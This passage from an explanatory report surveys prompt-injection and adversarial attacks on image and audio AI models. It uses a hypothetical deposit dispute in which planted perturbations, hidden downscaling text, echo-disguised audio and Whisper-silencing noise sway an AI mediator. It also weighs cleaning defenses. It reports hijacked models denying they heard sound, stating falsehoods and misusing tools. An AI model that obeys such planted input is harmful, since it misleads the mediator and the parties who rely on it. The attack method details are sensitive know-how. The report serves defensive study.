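InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 contain the same language model, which probably helped. The researchers also saved ten versions of each perturbation and reported the best one. An attacker could choose the best version only if he could test them. On GPT-4o, the only commercial model, neither a positive nor a negative slant appeared in the answers. Neutral answers became more common, but a picture that is harder to interpret might have the same effect.

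Two methods from 2026 were designed for transfer. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the user's whole task. In one test, the goal was to make the model respond as though the user had shown it a sheep and asked which animal was in the picture. Their method, CrossMPI, targets the final answer and also makes the vectors in the model's middle layers resemble those that the substitute task would produce. The researchers argue that a model combines the question with the picture in these layers.

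CrossMPI succeeded in 66 percent of cases on average across six open models, without using the weights of the model under attack. But five of the six date from 2023. On the newest, Qwen2.5-VL, it succeeded in 13 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the set of pictures, although an older method reached 56 percent on one set. Yang and colleagues include no commercial models in their main comparison. They also assume that the attacker knows the user's exact question, which the landlord normally does not.

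CrossMPI limits pixel changes to an average bound of 16/255, but allows larger changes on and near the main subject and smaller ones in the distant background. In the landlord's photo, the strongest changes would probably fall on the stain, where the mediator most needs to see detail.

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their method, CoTTA, changes a photo until several public image encoders give it vectors close to those for the attacker's sentence and for a picture of that sentence. It does this without calculating the probability of an answer. If a commercial model's encoder works similarly, the model may respond to the photo as if it contained the sentence. CoTTA also adds the sentence itself in very faint letters, and keeps all the changes together within 16/255. The attack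 is therefore partly a written instruction, and someone who raised the contrast might find the letters. Without the letters, success on GPT-4o in one test fell from 74 to 54 percent, so the other changes were often enough on their own.

### Why the published figures for CoTTA disagree

Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that rely on perturbations, with the same scans and the same two goals (tool calls and private data) as for their own attack with legible text. An earlier method called ARE scored 0 percent on every model. So did a stronger attack that the researchers built themselves by computing one perturbation against three open models. Neither method had any bound on how much it could change the picture, so greater visible damage did not help. CoTTA did slightly better, but far worse than in the tests by Ding and colleagues:

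| Test of CoTTA | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: caption replaced by a dictated sentence | 53% (GPT-5) | 81% (Gemini 2.5) | 7% (Claude 4.5) |
| Ding and colleagues: fixed wrong answer to a question | 58% (GPT-5) | 79% (Gemini 2.5) | 2% (Claude 4.5) |
| Chen and colleagues: private data | 1% (GPT-5.5) | 0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Chen and colleagues: exact tool call | 0% (GPT-5.5) | 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

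Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Ding and colleagues had a language model rate how similar each answer was to the dictated sentence, and counted any rating above 0.3 as a success. This threshold was generous for captions. GPT-4o's success rate was 74 percent, but the average rating over all pictures was only 0.34, so the successes averaged at most about 0.46. In the retests, by contrast, one wrong detail in a tool call counted as failure.

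But lenient scoring doesn't explain the second row. In that test, the attacker wanted the model to reply that none of the offered answers was right, whatever the question. GPT-4o gave that reply for 82 percent of the pictures, with an average rating of 0.82, so nearly every success must have matched the dictated answer almost exactly. Weaker methods scored between 0 and 3 percent in the same test, which suggests that the models seldom gave this answer on their own.

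CoTTA also works when the user asks a specific question. In the second row, where users did so, the attack did about as well on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 as it did with captions.

The difference could still come from the length and form of the output, the age of the models or the type of picture. Chen and colleagues stress the output. A classifier chooses among a limited number of labels, but a model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens can produce $N^L$ different answers of length $L$, and only one of them is the right tool call. They also tested newer models. They note that CoTTA works only on pictures of a fixed low resolution, which is a handicap with scanned documents. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Running the fixed-answer test on GPT-5.5 would show how much of the difference is due to newer models.

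### An exact tool call and a one-word finding

The zeros in the retests say little about whether a perturbation could tilt a finding. A little arithmetic shows how different the two goals are. Take the first section's example, a shift from 40 to 55 findings for the landlord in 100 runs. Researchers often measure such shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

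$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}-\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}\approx 0.6$$

A tool call that the question doesn't require starts from a far lower probability. If its first piece has a one-in-a-thousand chance, raising that to 90 percent takes a shift of about 9.1, roughly fifteen times as much. Every remaining piece must then also be correct. If the call has 20 pieces and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole call is right only 12 percent of the time.

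An attack that shifts the log-odds by 0.6 would score 0 percent in a test of exact tool calls and still win the landlord 15 extra findings in 100. Bailey and colleagues saw a hint of this when they tested a picture computed against two models on a third. The third model never produced the dictated sentence, but its loss, which measures how improbable the sentence is for that model, fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. The picture had made the sentence more likely, but the success rate did not reflect this. Chen and colleagues write that it is comparatively easy for an image to influence an answer or steer it in a particular direction.

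However, the slanted pictures, which are the nearest thing to a test of tilting, did not make GPT-4o's answers more positive or more negative. The Eiffel Tower experiment also shows that an exact output isn't always the harder goal. At 8/255, a fixed sentence succeeded 99 percent of the time and a consistent false fact 5 percent. With access to the model's weights, software can optimize a picture to produce one sentence, but a picture that plants a false fact has to produce an answer consistent with that fact for each new question. A finding such as "new" or "old" is short and fixed, which helps the attacker, but the model's reasons for it would also have to make sense to the mediator.

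The landlord may not need an instruction. He could try to alter the photo so that the model recognizes an old, dry stain as a fresh one. Ding and colleagues, describing earlier work, report that methods for making a model recognize one photograph as another succeed more than 90 percent of the time in captioning tests, even on GPT-4o. Those attacks replace the whole subject of a picture. Changing the apparent age of a stain is subtler, and they did not test it. But the attacks do transfer between models, and because they contain no instruction, training a model to ignore instructions in images would not stop them.

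Testing would help here, as it does with written instructions, but a tilt takes more runs to measure. The landlord would need about 100 runs on the clean photo and 100 on the altered one to distinguish a 15-point difference from chance. A researcher could run the same comparison. Until someone does, a failure to force tool calls is little reassurance to the tenant.

### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

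A photo can also hide ordinary writing that becomes legible only after software shrinks the photo. This works because people open the original file, while the model receives a smaller copy. Trail of Bits, a security company, drew attention to this method in 2025.

If software shrinks a photo by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction and discarding the rest, the model receives one pixel in sixteen. If the landlord writes his sentence using only those pixels, the full-size photo shows scattered, slightly odd dots, each surrounded by untouched plaster. In the small copy, the dots sit side by side and form letters. Averaging all sixteen pixels in each block makes this trick much harder, because the untouched pixels dilute the altered one. Common resizing methods fall between the two.

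Unlike a perturbation, such a photo does not depend on the model's weights. The attacker needs to know how the software resizes pictures, or find out by testing. Even GPT-5.5, which ignored faint text, might follow the instruction, because downscaling could give the model conspicuous, readable text while the tenant and the mediator see almost none.

Anyone who can look at the small copy can easily expose the trick. Dispute services could show that copy to the mediator next to the original. Opening the photo in an ordinary viewer is a weaker check. The viewer also shrinks the photo to fit the screen, but it may use a smoother method that blends the dots away.

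### Images that stop a model from answering

A perturbation can also make a model refuse to answer. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImageProtector, a tool for people who post personal photos and don't want strangers to analyze them with AI. It uses the same kind of search as above, with a polite refusal as the desired answer and a bound of 8/255. The researchers tested it on six open models, with full access to the weights. The models refused 95 percent of the time on average when the owner had guessed the question exactly, and 86 percent of the time when the owner had prepared only for general questions.

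A party could use this on an exhibit that hurts its case, such as a photo that a service's rules require it to file. It can also happen innocently, for example if the tenant protected her photos of the flat before posting them online, years before the deposit dispute, and then filed the same copies as evidence.

A refusal does less damage than a false finding because the mediator notices it and can look at the photo themselves. It could still mislead someone who mistook it for the model's usual caution about personal pictures. In a large file, a summary might also omit an exhibit that the model declined to describe.

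More troublingly, the effect extended beyond questions about the protected picture. When Shao and colleagues asked general-knowledge questions with the picture still in the input, the models refused 84 to 94 percent of the time on average. One protected photo among the exhibits might therefore keep a model from discussing the inventory too, although the experiments did not include several exhibits at once. Repeating a question over several rounds helped a little, lowering the refusal rate for the general version from 88 to about 70 percent.

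All this applies to open models whose weights the photo's owner has. Shao and colleagues say their method does not extend to commercial models. A mediator who runs an open model on an office computer to keep the file confidential would therefore be more exposed to this kind of attack than one who uses a commercial service.

### What printing and scanning would do

The landlord in the deposit case files his photo digitally, so he does not have to print it, and he can alter the scan of the inventory after scanning. But a mediator's office may print the exhibits for a hearing and scan the bundle later, or a party may submit evidence on paper.

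None of the experiments described above involved a printer, so the likely effect of printing is an inference from what it does to pixels. A printer turns colors into dots of ink, and a scanner measures the page on a new grid that is slightly shifted and rotated. Many color values would change by more than eight steps, so a perturbation that depends on exact values in exact places would probably not survive. Even mild digital noise, with a typical size of about five steps, cut ImageProtector's refusal rate from over 90 percent to almost nothing. Text hidden for downscaling should be just as fragile, since it depends on which pixels the software keeps.

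An attacker can prepare for such treatment. CrossMPI computes a single perturbation on six versions of the picture, including rotated, rescaled, blurred and noisy ones, so that it works on all of them. Bailey and colleagues' most durable attack, a square patch computed to work anywhere in the picture, withstood heavy noise and compression. But the patch had to cover about half of the picture to work reliably, so a tenant would notice it. A legible note taped to the wall would still be readable after the same printing and scanning.

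## Can a recording carry an instruction that listeners do not notice?

A recording can carry an instruction that listeners miss, at least when the attacker has the audio model's weights. The successful attacks on commercial systems described below involve models that their makers also release openly, or a close relative of one. A doctored recording can also do harm without an instruction, because a short burst of noise can make a model return an empty transcript.

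A planted sound could enter the voicemail in the deposit case during the call or after the tenant saves the message as a file. The phone network compresses the call, which can damage a sound planted while the landlord's agent is speaking. If the tenant adds a sound to the saved file before submitting it, phone compression cannot damage it because the added sound never passes through the network.

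A traditional phone call carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz (cycles per second), while a young person hears from about 20 to 20,000. Mobile networks usually send a compact description of the speech, and the receiving phone rebuilds the sound from it. These limits affect four kinds of planted sound differently:

| Planted sound | Does it survive a phone call? | Does it reach a model that gets only a transcript? |
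|---|---|---|
| A spoken sentence anyone can hear | Yes | Yes, as words the mediator can read |
| Speech masked by traffic noise | Partly, since phones often suppress background sound | Only if the speech recognizer picks it up |
| Sound outside normal hearing | No, unless the microphone has already turned it into audible sound | Not as words, though it may cause errors |
| A perturbation of ordinary audio | Uncertain | Only if it was built to fool the recognizer |

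The middle column is mostly inferred from how phone networks treat sound, because the main study of perturbations did not test phone or MP3 compression.

### A spoken sentence that changes the score

The simplest attack is to say the instruction aloud. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) added sounds and spoken sentences to recordings, then gave the recordings to five audio models with a typed question. They needed no access to the models' weights and computed no perturbation. Most of the speech was synthetic, but the results hardly changed when they repeated two of the tests with real voices.

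They set up four scenarios. In the first, a background noise misled the model about where a conversation took place. A toilet flush, for example, changed its answer from an office to a bathroom. Whether this counts as a successful attack is debatable, since a person might draw the same conclusion. That also shows why it matters for evidence, because added street noise could lead a model to place the agent nowhere near the flat when he called.

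In the second scenario, the recording contained a spoken question that competed with the user's typed one. In the third, it contained a prejudiced remark about men or women, and the researchers measured whether the model's answers about the speaker became biased. GPT-4o-audio-preview answered the wrong question in 97 percent of the attacks in the second scenario but barely changed its answers after the remark in the third, so a model's resistance to one kind of planted speech is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

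The fourth scenario, which the researchers call judgment hijacking, is the closest to a mediator's task. The user asks the model to score a recording from 1 to 5. In one version, the model scores the speaker's emotion, with fear and sadness at the bottom and happiness at the top. In the other, it scores sound quality, and the researchers added noise and distortion to some recordings. The attacker adds a spoken claim that the voice in the recording sets the standard for the top score. In the published examples, the scores for a fearful voice and a badly distorted recording both rise from 1 to 5.

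To compare the models, Hou and colleagues calculated a judgment robustness index:

$$\text{JRI}=1-\frac{|\mu_{\text{attacked}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}|}{\max(|\mu_{\text{good}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}|,\;0.01)}\,(1-p)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average score of the recordings that deserve a low mark, $\mu_{\text{attacked}}$ is their average with the planted sentence, and $\mu_{\text{good}}$ is the average of the recordings that deserve a high mark. The value $p$ comes from a significance test and is close to zero when chance alone would rarely produce such a shift. Suppose poor recordings average 1 and good ones 5. If the planted sentence raises the poor ones to 3, it closes half the gap, so the index is about 0.5.

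| Model | Competing question: attacks that failed | Index for emotion | Index for sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 3% | no result | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Salmonn | 48% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 94% | 0.29 | 0.81 |

An index of 0.04 means that the planted sentence moved Qwen-omni-turbo's scores for poor recordings by at least 96 percent of the distance between poor and good. The same model resisted 92 percent of the competing questions. A model that has learned to ignore orders to do a different task may still accept a sentence about how to score, because that sentence doesn't order a different task.

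Salmonn's high values are harder to interpret. A model that gave every recording a 3 would get a perfect index of 1, because no planted sentence would change its scores. The emotion column may also be unreliable, because Phi-4-multimodal ranks first on that task in the paper's text but last in its table.

A mediator might ask a model to rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly an agent's voicemail released a tenant from paying for a wall. The tenant could add a voice to the recording that says a remark in this tone counts as a firm promise. For this to work, the tenant would have to guess that the mediator uses a score, and the mediator would have to miss a sentence that anyone who played the message could hear. That is unlikely with a single short voicemail, but easier to imagine with hours of recorded calls that only the model processes.

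Better models may not solve this problem. After further training to follow instructions, Salmonn resisted 27 percent of competing questions, down from 48 percent.

### A murmur under the traffic

The traffic noise already in the agent's voicemail could cover a quiet sentence, but it also makes the sentence harder for the model to pick up. If a passing lorry fills a range of frequencies, little trace of a murmur in that range reaches the audio encoder. The attacker needs a volume at which the model can still make out the words but an inattentive person can't.

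The tests by Hou and colleagues suggest that this level may be hard to find. In the sound-quality task, nearly all the models became steadily easier to mislead as the planted speech grew louder, and some results varied widely at low volume. Most models also resisted better when the planted speech was played faster, so speeding up a sentence to hide it would tend to make it less effective. The researchers did not ask listeners whether they noticed the quieter versions.

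When a speech recognizer transcribes the recording for the model, it may leave out or garble a murmured instruction. If the instruction does appear in the transcript, the mediator can read it, but the model receives it as typed text, which it follows more readily than speech.

A more refined version hides a computed change where louder sounds will keep listeners from hearing it. Audio formats such as MP3 save space by discarding much of what listeners would not hear, so they tend to remove material from the same places.

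### Sounds too high or too low to hear

Attackers can use ultrasound against a microphone, but it is of little use in an audio file. A digital recording with $f_s$ samples per second can represent frequencies only up to $f_s/2$. Whisper works with 16,000 samples per second, so it receives nothing above 8,000 hertz, a frequency well within human hearing.

Ultrasound played in a room can put a spoken command into a recording without anyone there hearing it, because microphones respond slightly unevenly to loud signals. If a very high tone swells and fades in the pattern of the command, the microphone can produce a faint copy of it at ordinary pitch. That copy is audible in the recording, so someone who plays an audio exhibit carefully could hear it.

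In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern of very low tones that carries no instruction but makes models worse at understanding whatever else is in the recording. They built the pattern once, using the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, and reused it on five other models, including GPT-audio-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the pattern's audibility at 1.33 on average, compared with 1.17 for clean audio.

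Accuracy fell most when the models had to recognize emotion in a voice. StepAudio2 Mini fell from 75 to 8 percent correct and Qwen2.5-Omni from 47 to 8 percent. Guessing among the eight emotions would score about 12 percent. GPT-audio-mini's fall from 9 percent to zero means little, because it was already doing no better than guessing. On general questions about speech, sounds and music, Qwen2.5-Omni dropped from 73 to 61 percent and GPT-audio-mini from 61 to 50.

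Ordinary random noise lowered scores nearly as much as the low tones did, cutting StepAudio2 Mini to 12 percent on the emotion test. The low tones differ mainly in that people don't hear them. A mediator who asked a model whether the agent sounded serious or sarcastic might get a worthless answer even though the recording sounded perfectly clear.

A traditional phone call would cut out these tones, so the agent could not use one to send them to the tenant's voicemail. The tenant could add them to the saved file, but they would hurt her if the voicemail helps her case. They would suit a party who has to hand over a damaging recording. Zhang and colleagues also propose detecting the tones and asking the speaker for a second recording, but nobody can ask the agent to leave the same voicemail again.

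### An instruction disguised as an echo

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went much further with AudioHijack, an attack that computes changes to an ordinary recording. These researchers are not the team that added lines of text to scanned documents. According to CyberInsider, they were to present the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

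The search works like the one for a perturbed photo, and the dictated reply can again contain an instruction that the model then follows.

One extra problem with sound is that some audio models replace each fragment with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and this abrupt switch prevents the software from calculating which small change would help. The researchers used a smoother approximation during the search. Another problem is that the attacker can't see the user's request, so the researchers computed each recording against 100 different requests and pushed the model to give more weight to the recording than to the request. On one model, recordings computed for a single pair of requests worked on new requests 18 to 65 percent of the time, while those computed for many requests worked more than 77 percent of the time.

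The third problem was hiding the change. Most earlier attacks added a faint pattern $\delta$ to the recording $x$, which people tend to hear as electronic noise. AudioHijack instead passes each short stretch of sound through a filter $h_k$:

$$\hat{x}_k = x_k * h_k$$

The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, which combines delayed and scaled copies of the sound, as a real room does when its walls reflect a voice. The search starts from the measured echo of a real room and penalizes large changes to it, so the result resembles a voice with natural echo.

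The researchers tested 13 open models with between two and nine billion parameters, among them Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini. They tried to produce six kinds of misbehavior: denying that there was any sound, refusing requests, stating falsehoods, passing on malicious links, adopting a persona and misusing software tools. On requests they had not used to develop the attack, average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15 to 42 percent, perhaps because it recognizes only 1,000 distinct sound fragments, which limits the attack's search.

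A voicemail is long enough for this attack. When the attack altered 10 seconds of sound, at least 75 percent of attempts on Voxtral-Mini worked. In longer recordings, the researchers altered only 15 seconds and tried to make the small model Gemma-3n produce a reply denying that it had heard anything. This worked 97 percent of the time in a one-minute clip and 58 percent of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89 percent. The 15-second alterations took between half an hour and two hours to compute on two graphics cards.

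None of the six kinds of misbehavior tested was a slanted assessment of evidence. The closest was stating a fixed falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. A tenant could make a model say a fixed sentence about what the agent promised, but the tests do not show that the model would maintain the claim under follow-up questions. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes corrected the planted falsehood later in their answers.

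### Would anyone hear the difference?

Chen and colleagues measured distortion with software and did not run a listening test, although press reports described the changes as nearly imperceptible. For speech, the remaining difference had about 1/850 of the power of the recording, and the altered audio scored 3.2 out of a maximum of about 4.5 on a standard estimate of perceived quality. The usual noise-like changes scored at most 2.2.

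The comparison also understates how much the attack changes the recording. The researchers measured the altered recording against a version of the original that already had an echo added, so the echo did not count as distortion. Someone who had never heard the voicemail might believe it was recorded in a stairwell, but someone who still had the original could notice that the agent now seemed to be in a different room. The researchers published audio samples, but these can't replace a test with listeners who don't know which version they are hearing.

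The closest evidence on compression comes from a detection test. Chen and colleagues resampled, filtered and otherwise distorted recordings to see whether the model's output would change more for doctored recordings than for clean ones. One of the distortions was linear predictive coding, which many mobile phone codecs also use. None of the distortions separated the two groups much better than guessing. The researchers suspect that much of the echo-like change survived, which is plausible because an echo spreads over many samples and does not depend on exact values the way a perturbation in a photo does. But they did not report how often the attack still worked after the recordings were distorted. They also tested other defenses. A warning in the prompt made little difference for most goals, and the best detector, which examined the model's internal attention, missed 31 percent of attacks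 once the attacker adapted.

### Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues also attacked three commercial voice models through the interfaces that paying developers use. Microsoft's Azure service ran one of them and Mistral the other two. They computed the recordings on open models on their own machines, chose 50 that had worked there for each goal, and sent them to the companies. The success rates, in percent, for three of the six goals were:

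| Dictated behavior | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies hearing anything | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| States a falsehood | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

These figures look far worse than the results for perturbed images, which almost never produced an exact tool call on a commercial model. The difference is mainly that the attacker knew more about the models. Microsoft and Mistral publish open versions of the first two, so the researchers could prepare on near-copies. The rates were lower for Voxtral Small, which shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different language model. Chen and colleagues write that the attack does not yet transfer well between model families, and they did not test any commercial audio model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

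Futurism's *The Quiet Place* presents the need for full access to the weights as a catch, "at least for now", and adds that many commercial systems are built on open models. A dispute service built on an open audio model therefore gives a technically skilled party the same advantage the researchers had. The researchers told Microsoft and Mistral about their findings before publishing. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft welcomed the findings and pointed out that developers can add safeguards in their own applications, while Mistral did not respond.

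### Attacks on the transcript

AudioHijack targets models that take in sound directly. A separate speech recognizer would probably transcribe the doctored voicemail normally, since the words remain intelligible. But an attacker can target the recognizer instead.

Researchers have hidden instructions in recordings since before audio-language models existed. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists several teams that by 2018 and 2019 could make a speech recognizer write a sentence of their choosing, and a 2023 study that made Whisper transcribe speech wrongly. Changing a single word in the voicemail's transcript could be enough. If "don't worry about the wall" becomes "do worry about the wall", the transcript supports the landlord and contains nothing suspicious.

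Raina and colleagues used a cruder attack that made Whisper write nothing at all. Whisper stops when it produces a special end-of-transcript marker. The researchers used the model's weights to compute a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce this marker first. They computed a separate sound for each of eight versions of Whisper and put it in front of recordings that had not been used to compute it. The transcript was empty for between 97.8 and 99.7 percent of the recordings. Random noise of the same length had no effect.

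Listeners would probably hear the sound as a brief burst of static, quieter than the speech that follows. Few people would find that odd at the start of a voicemail. But the test recordings averaged only about 18 words, and the attack failed mostly on longer ones. With the medium-sized Whisper model, the recordings that the attack failed to silence averaged 43 words, though their transcripts were still cut to an average of 25. Whisper also processes long recordings in windows of up to 30 seconds, so one burst at the start would probably suppress the transcript of only the first window.

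A mediator would wonder why the only voicemail in a case had an empty transcript, but might not notice an empty transcript in a folder of 200 calls, some of them missed or silent.

These attacks are closely tied to the recognizer they target. When Zhang and colleagues tried the muting attack on the six models in their low-frequency study, accuracy on general questions fell by no more than four percentage points. An older attack, which forces a chosen transcript on the early recognizer DeepSpeech, reduced it by at most about five. A party who doesn't know whether the mediator's software uses Whisper or something else would therefore have to guess which recognizer to target. Comparing transcripts from two recognizers would expose many such attacks, although ordinary transcription differences on a noisy voicemail would cause false alarms.

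### A file is easier to attack than a room

Much of the research on audio attacks concerns sound played near a phone or smart speaker. The loudspeaker, the air and the microphone each alter that sound before it reaches the model. The attacker also cannot predict exactly when the victim will speak, which makes it impractical to lay a computed pattern over someone's words in a live conversation. Partly for this reason, Raina and colleagues put their sound before the speech.

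A party who submits a file does not face these difficulties. The tenant can align a pattern with the agent's words to the exact audio sample. She can add low tones directly to the file, whereas playing them in a room would require a powerful loudspeaker. She can also test the file beforehand, as the landlord could with his photo. If she expects the dispute service to convert recordings to MP3, she can convert hers first and keep only a version that still works.

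The advantage shrinks if someone plays the exhibit aloud. If the mediator plays the voicemail from a laptop during an online hearing, an AI assistant taking notes receives the recording after it has passed through a speaker, a microphone and the meeting software's compression. Chen and colleagues name online meetings as a likely setting for AudioHijack, but they supplied their recordings to the models as data and left tests on complete platforms and devices for later work. An audible sentence would easily survive this processing, but everyone present would hear it.

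## What does cleaning an image or recording destroy?

Cleaning, or sanitizing, an exhibit means altering or replacing it to remove any instructions before the model reads it. The mediator keeps the original and gives the model an altered copy. Most methods remove whatever is small, faint or quiet, which includes many perturbations but also evidence such as a hairline crack, a pencil note or a hesitation in someone's voice. Large, legible text often survives, and an attacker who knows the method can often prepare for the cleaning.

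### Re-encoding, downscaling, blur and noise

Re-encoding saves a picture again in a compressed format, usually JPEG. The software splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $q$:

$$\hat{c}=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

Suppose the step is 40 and a pattern has a strength of 82, which the software rounds to 80. If a perturbation raises the strength to 88, the software still rounds it to 80, which removes the perturbation. But a faint pencil stroke in an otherwise blank block may have a strength of 15, which the software rounds to zero, erasing the stroke. Lower quality settings use larger steps and lose more detail.

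Rounding explains only part of JPEG's protection. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) predicted the share of pattern strengths that rounding would return to their original values. That share correlated only weakly with how well JPEG protected the model, at 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on web-shop pages.

Downscaling by averaging merges neighboring pixels. In a photo 4,000 pixels wide that shows two meters of wall, each pixel covers half a millimeter. A crack half a millimeter wide and 40 steps darker than the plaster fills one column of pixels. Halving the resolution leaves the crack only 20 steps darker than the wall, and halving it again leaves 10. Enlarging the picture restores its size but not the contrast. A note in marker pen, with strokes five millimeters wide, loses almost nothing. If the software discards pixels instead of averaging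 them, downscaling can also bring out hidden text, as described earlier.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. This makes a crack fainter and softens the edge of a stain, and that edge may help show whether the stain had dried.

Adding noise changes every color value by a random amount. Weak noise can disrupt a perturbation, as it did with ImageProtector, but instructions written in large letters remain readable through much stronger noise.

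### Legible text in a scan

Chen and colleagues ran their finished attack images, the scans with a dictated opening at the top, through two of these processes. One saved the scan as a JPEG of much lower quality. The other halved the resolution and then enlarged the scan to its original size. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model still made the attacker's tool call:

| Processing | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
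|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Low-quality JPEG | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Resolution halved and restored | 4 | 25 | 57 |

Halving the resolution stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-5.5, but more than half still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a mediator who tested this cleaning only on GPT-5.5 would overestimate how well it works. The Gemini result is consistent with the earlier finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro follows tiny and faint text that the other two models mostly ignore. That finding doesn't explain the Claude Opus 4.7 result as well, because Claude resisted instructions in the smallest type about as well as GPT-5.5 did, but resisted those in the halved scans much less well. Halving blurs the letters without making them smaller, and blur evidently affects models differently than small type does.

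These figures probably understate the risk, because the attacks were not adaptive, that is, not designed against the particular defense in use. Chen and colleagues searched for wording that worked on unprocessed scans and only then applied the cleaning.

The test also did not measure how well the models could still answer the genuine questions about the processed scans. It measured only how often the attacks worked, so if halving the resolution of the inventory removed both a planted line and the pencil note beside "walls", that would count as a success in this table.

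### What noise costs when nobody has attacked

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a benchmark that measures both whether a model follows a planted instruction and how well it answers the user's question. Each test item combines an ordinary question about a picture, video or recording with a planted instruction to print ten random characters. The instruction is a block of black text on white attached to one side of a picture, a three-second clip of text in a video, or a sentence in a synthetic voice in a recording. The clips and spoken sentences are inserted at the beginning, middle or end. The benchmark has 1,000 test items for each medium.

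The benchmark records how often the model answers the user's question correctly, with and without the planted instruction, and how often it follows the attacker fully or in part. Because the instruction never covers the original material, a perfect cleaning method would lose nothing. In real exhibits, the instruction will often overlap the evidence, so removing it could destroy some of that evidence.

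Lu and colleagues compared their defense, which changes the model's internal activity (covered in a later section), with simpler methods, including adding random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 150 on a scale from 0 to 255 for pictures and video, and its peaks reached half the maximum amplitude for recordings. In recordings, it stopped the model Kimi-Audio from following the attacker's instructions at all, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on clean recordings from 65.7 to 41.0 percent.

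Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, repeated the comparison on two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, with about three billion and seven billion parameters. The table shows percentages without noise and then with it:

| Model and medium | Follows the attacker | Correct answers on clean files |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, audio | 18.4 → 0 | 60.6 → 34.5 |
| 3B, pictures | 4.8 → 0 | 51.7 → 39.1 |
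| 3B, video | 29.0 → 11.4 | 38.0 → 26.4 |
| 7B, audio | 12.4 → 0 | 66.6 → 43.0 |
| 7B, pictures | 9.4 → 0 | 59.3 → 41.7 |
| 7B, video | 18.7 → 35.8 | 38.3 → 25.5 |

The last row is the strangest, because noise nearly doubled the rate at which the larger model followed the attacker. Lu and colleagues saw a smaller rise on another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 16.8 to 22.4 percent. The planted clip fills the whole frame with writing, so the noise may have damaged the rest of the video more than it damaged the letters, leaving the instruction as the clearest part, though nobody has tested that explanation.

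The table leaves out a benefit of adding noise. On recordings that contained an attack, the smaller model answered the user's question correctly 25.9 percent of the time without noise and 33.7 percent with it. Noise therefore raised accuracy by 7.8 points on attacked recordings and lowered it by 26.1 points on clean ones. It would raise overall accuracy only if more than 77 percent of the recordings contained an attack (26.1 / (26.1 + 7.8)). A mediator might accept some loss of accuracy to keep a party from dictating the result, but most parties presumably don't plant instructions, and most of the lost accuracy would fall on them.

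The picture results may also understate the damage noise does. Each picture question comes with a written passage that the noise doesn't alter, so a model can sometimes answer without seeing the picture clearly. A model examining the stain would have no such passage to use.

### Cutting out the instruction

If someone knows where the instruction is, they can paint over that part of a photo or silence those seconds of sound, which does much less damage because the rest stays unchanged. Hong and colleagues did this to prepare training material, using white patches, silence and black frames. They knew the exact regions because the benchmark includes the location of each instruction. A mediator would have to find the instruction first, and a perturbation may cover the whole picture.

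Lu and colleagues used other AI models to find and remove the embedded instructions. They prompted an image editor to delete the instructions from each picture and used a similar tool for video, but had no suitable editor available for background sound. On pictures, editing worked better than adding noise. Qwen2-VL-7B no longer followed the attacker's instructions, and its accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 49.6 to 49.3 percent. Editing took about 13 seconds per picture. The video tool took more than nine minutes per clip, and accuracy on clean clips fell from 37.6 to 32.9 percent.

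The picture editor did more harm with a different model, InternVL3.5-8B. Editing clean pictures lowered the model's accuracy on them from 65.5 to 57.2 percent, while its accuracy on attacked pictures after editing was 64.1 percent. One possible reason is that an editor told to delete instructions from a picture that has none may delete or redraw something else. Tenancy papers are a hard case for such an editor because they contain real instructions. If the inventory says "tenant to report damp at once", that line may determine who pays to repair the wall, and an editor could easily mistake it for an attack.

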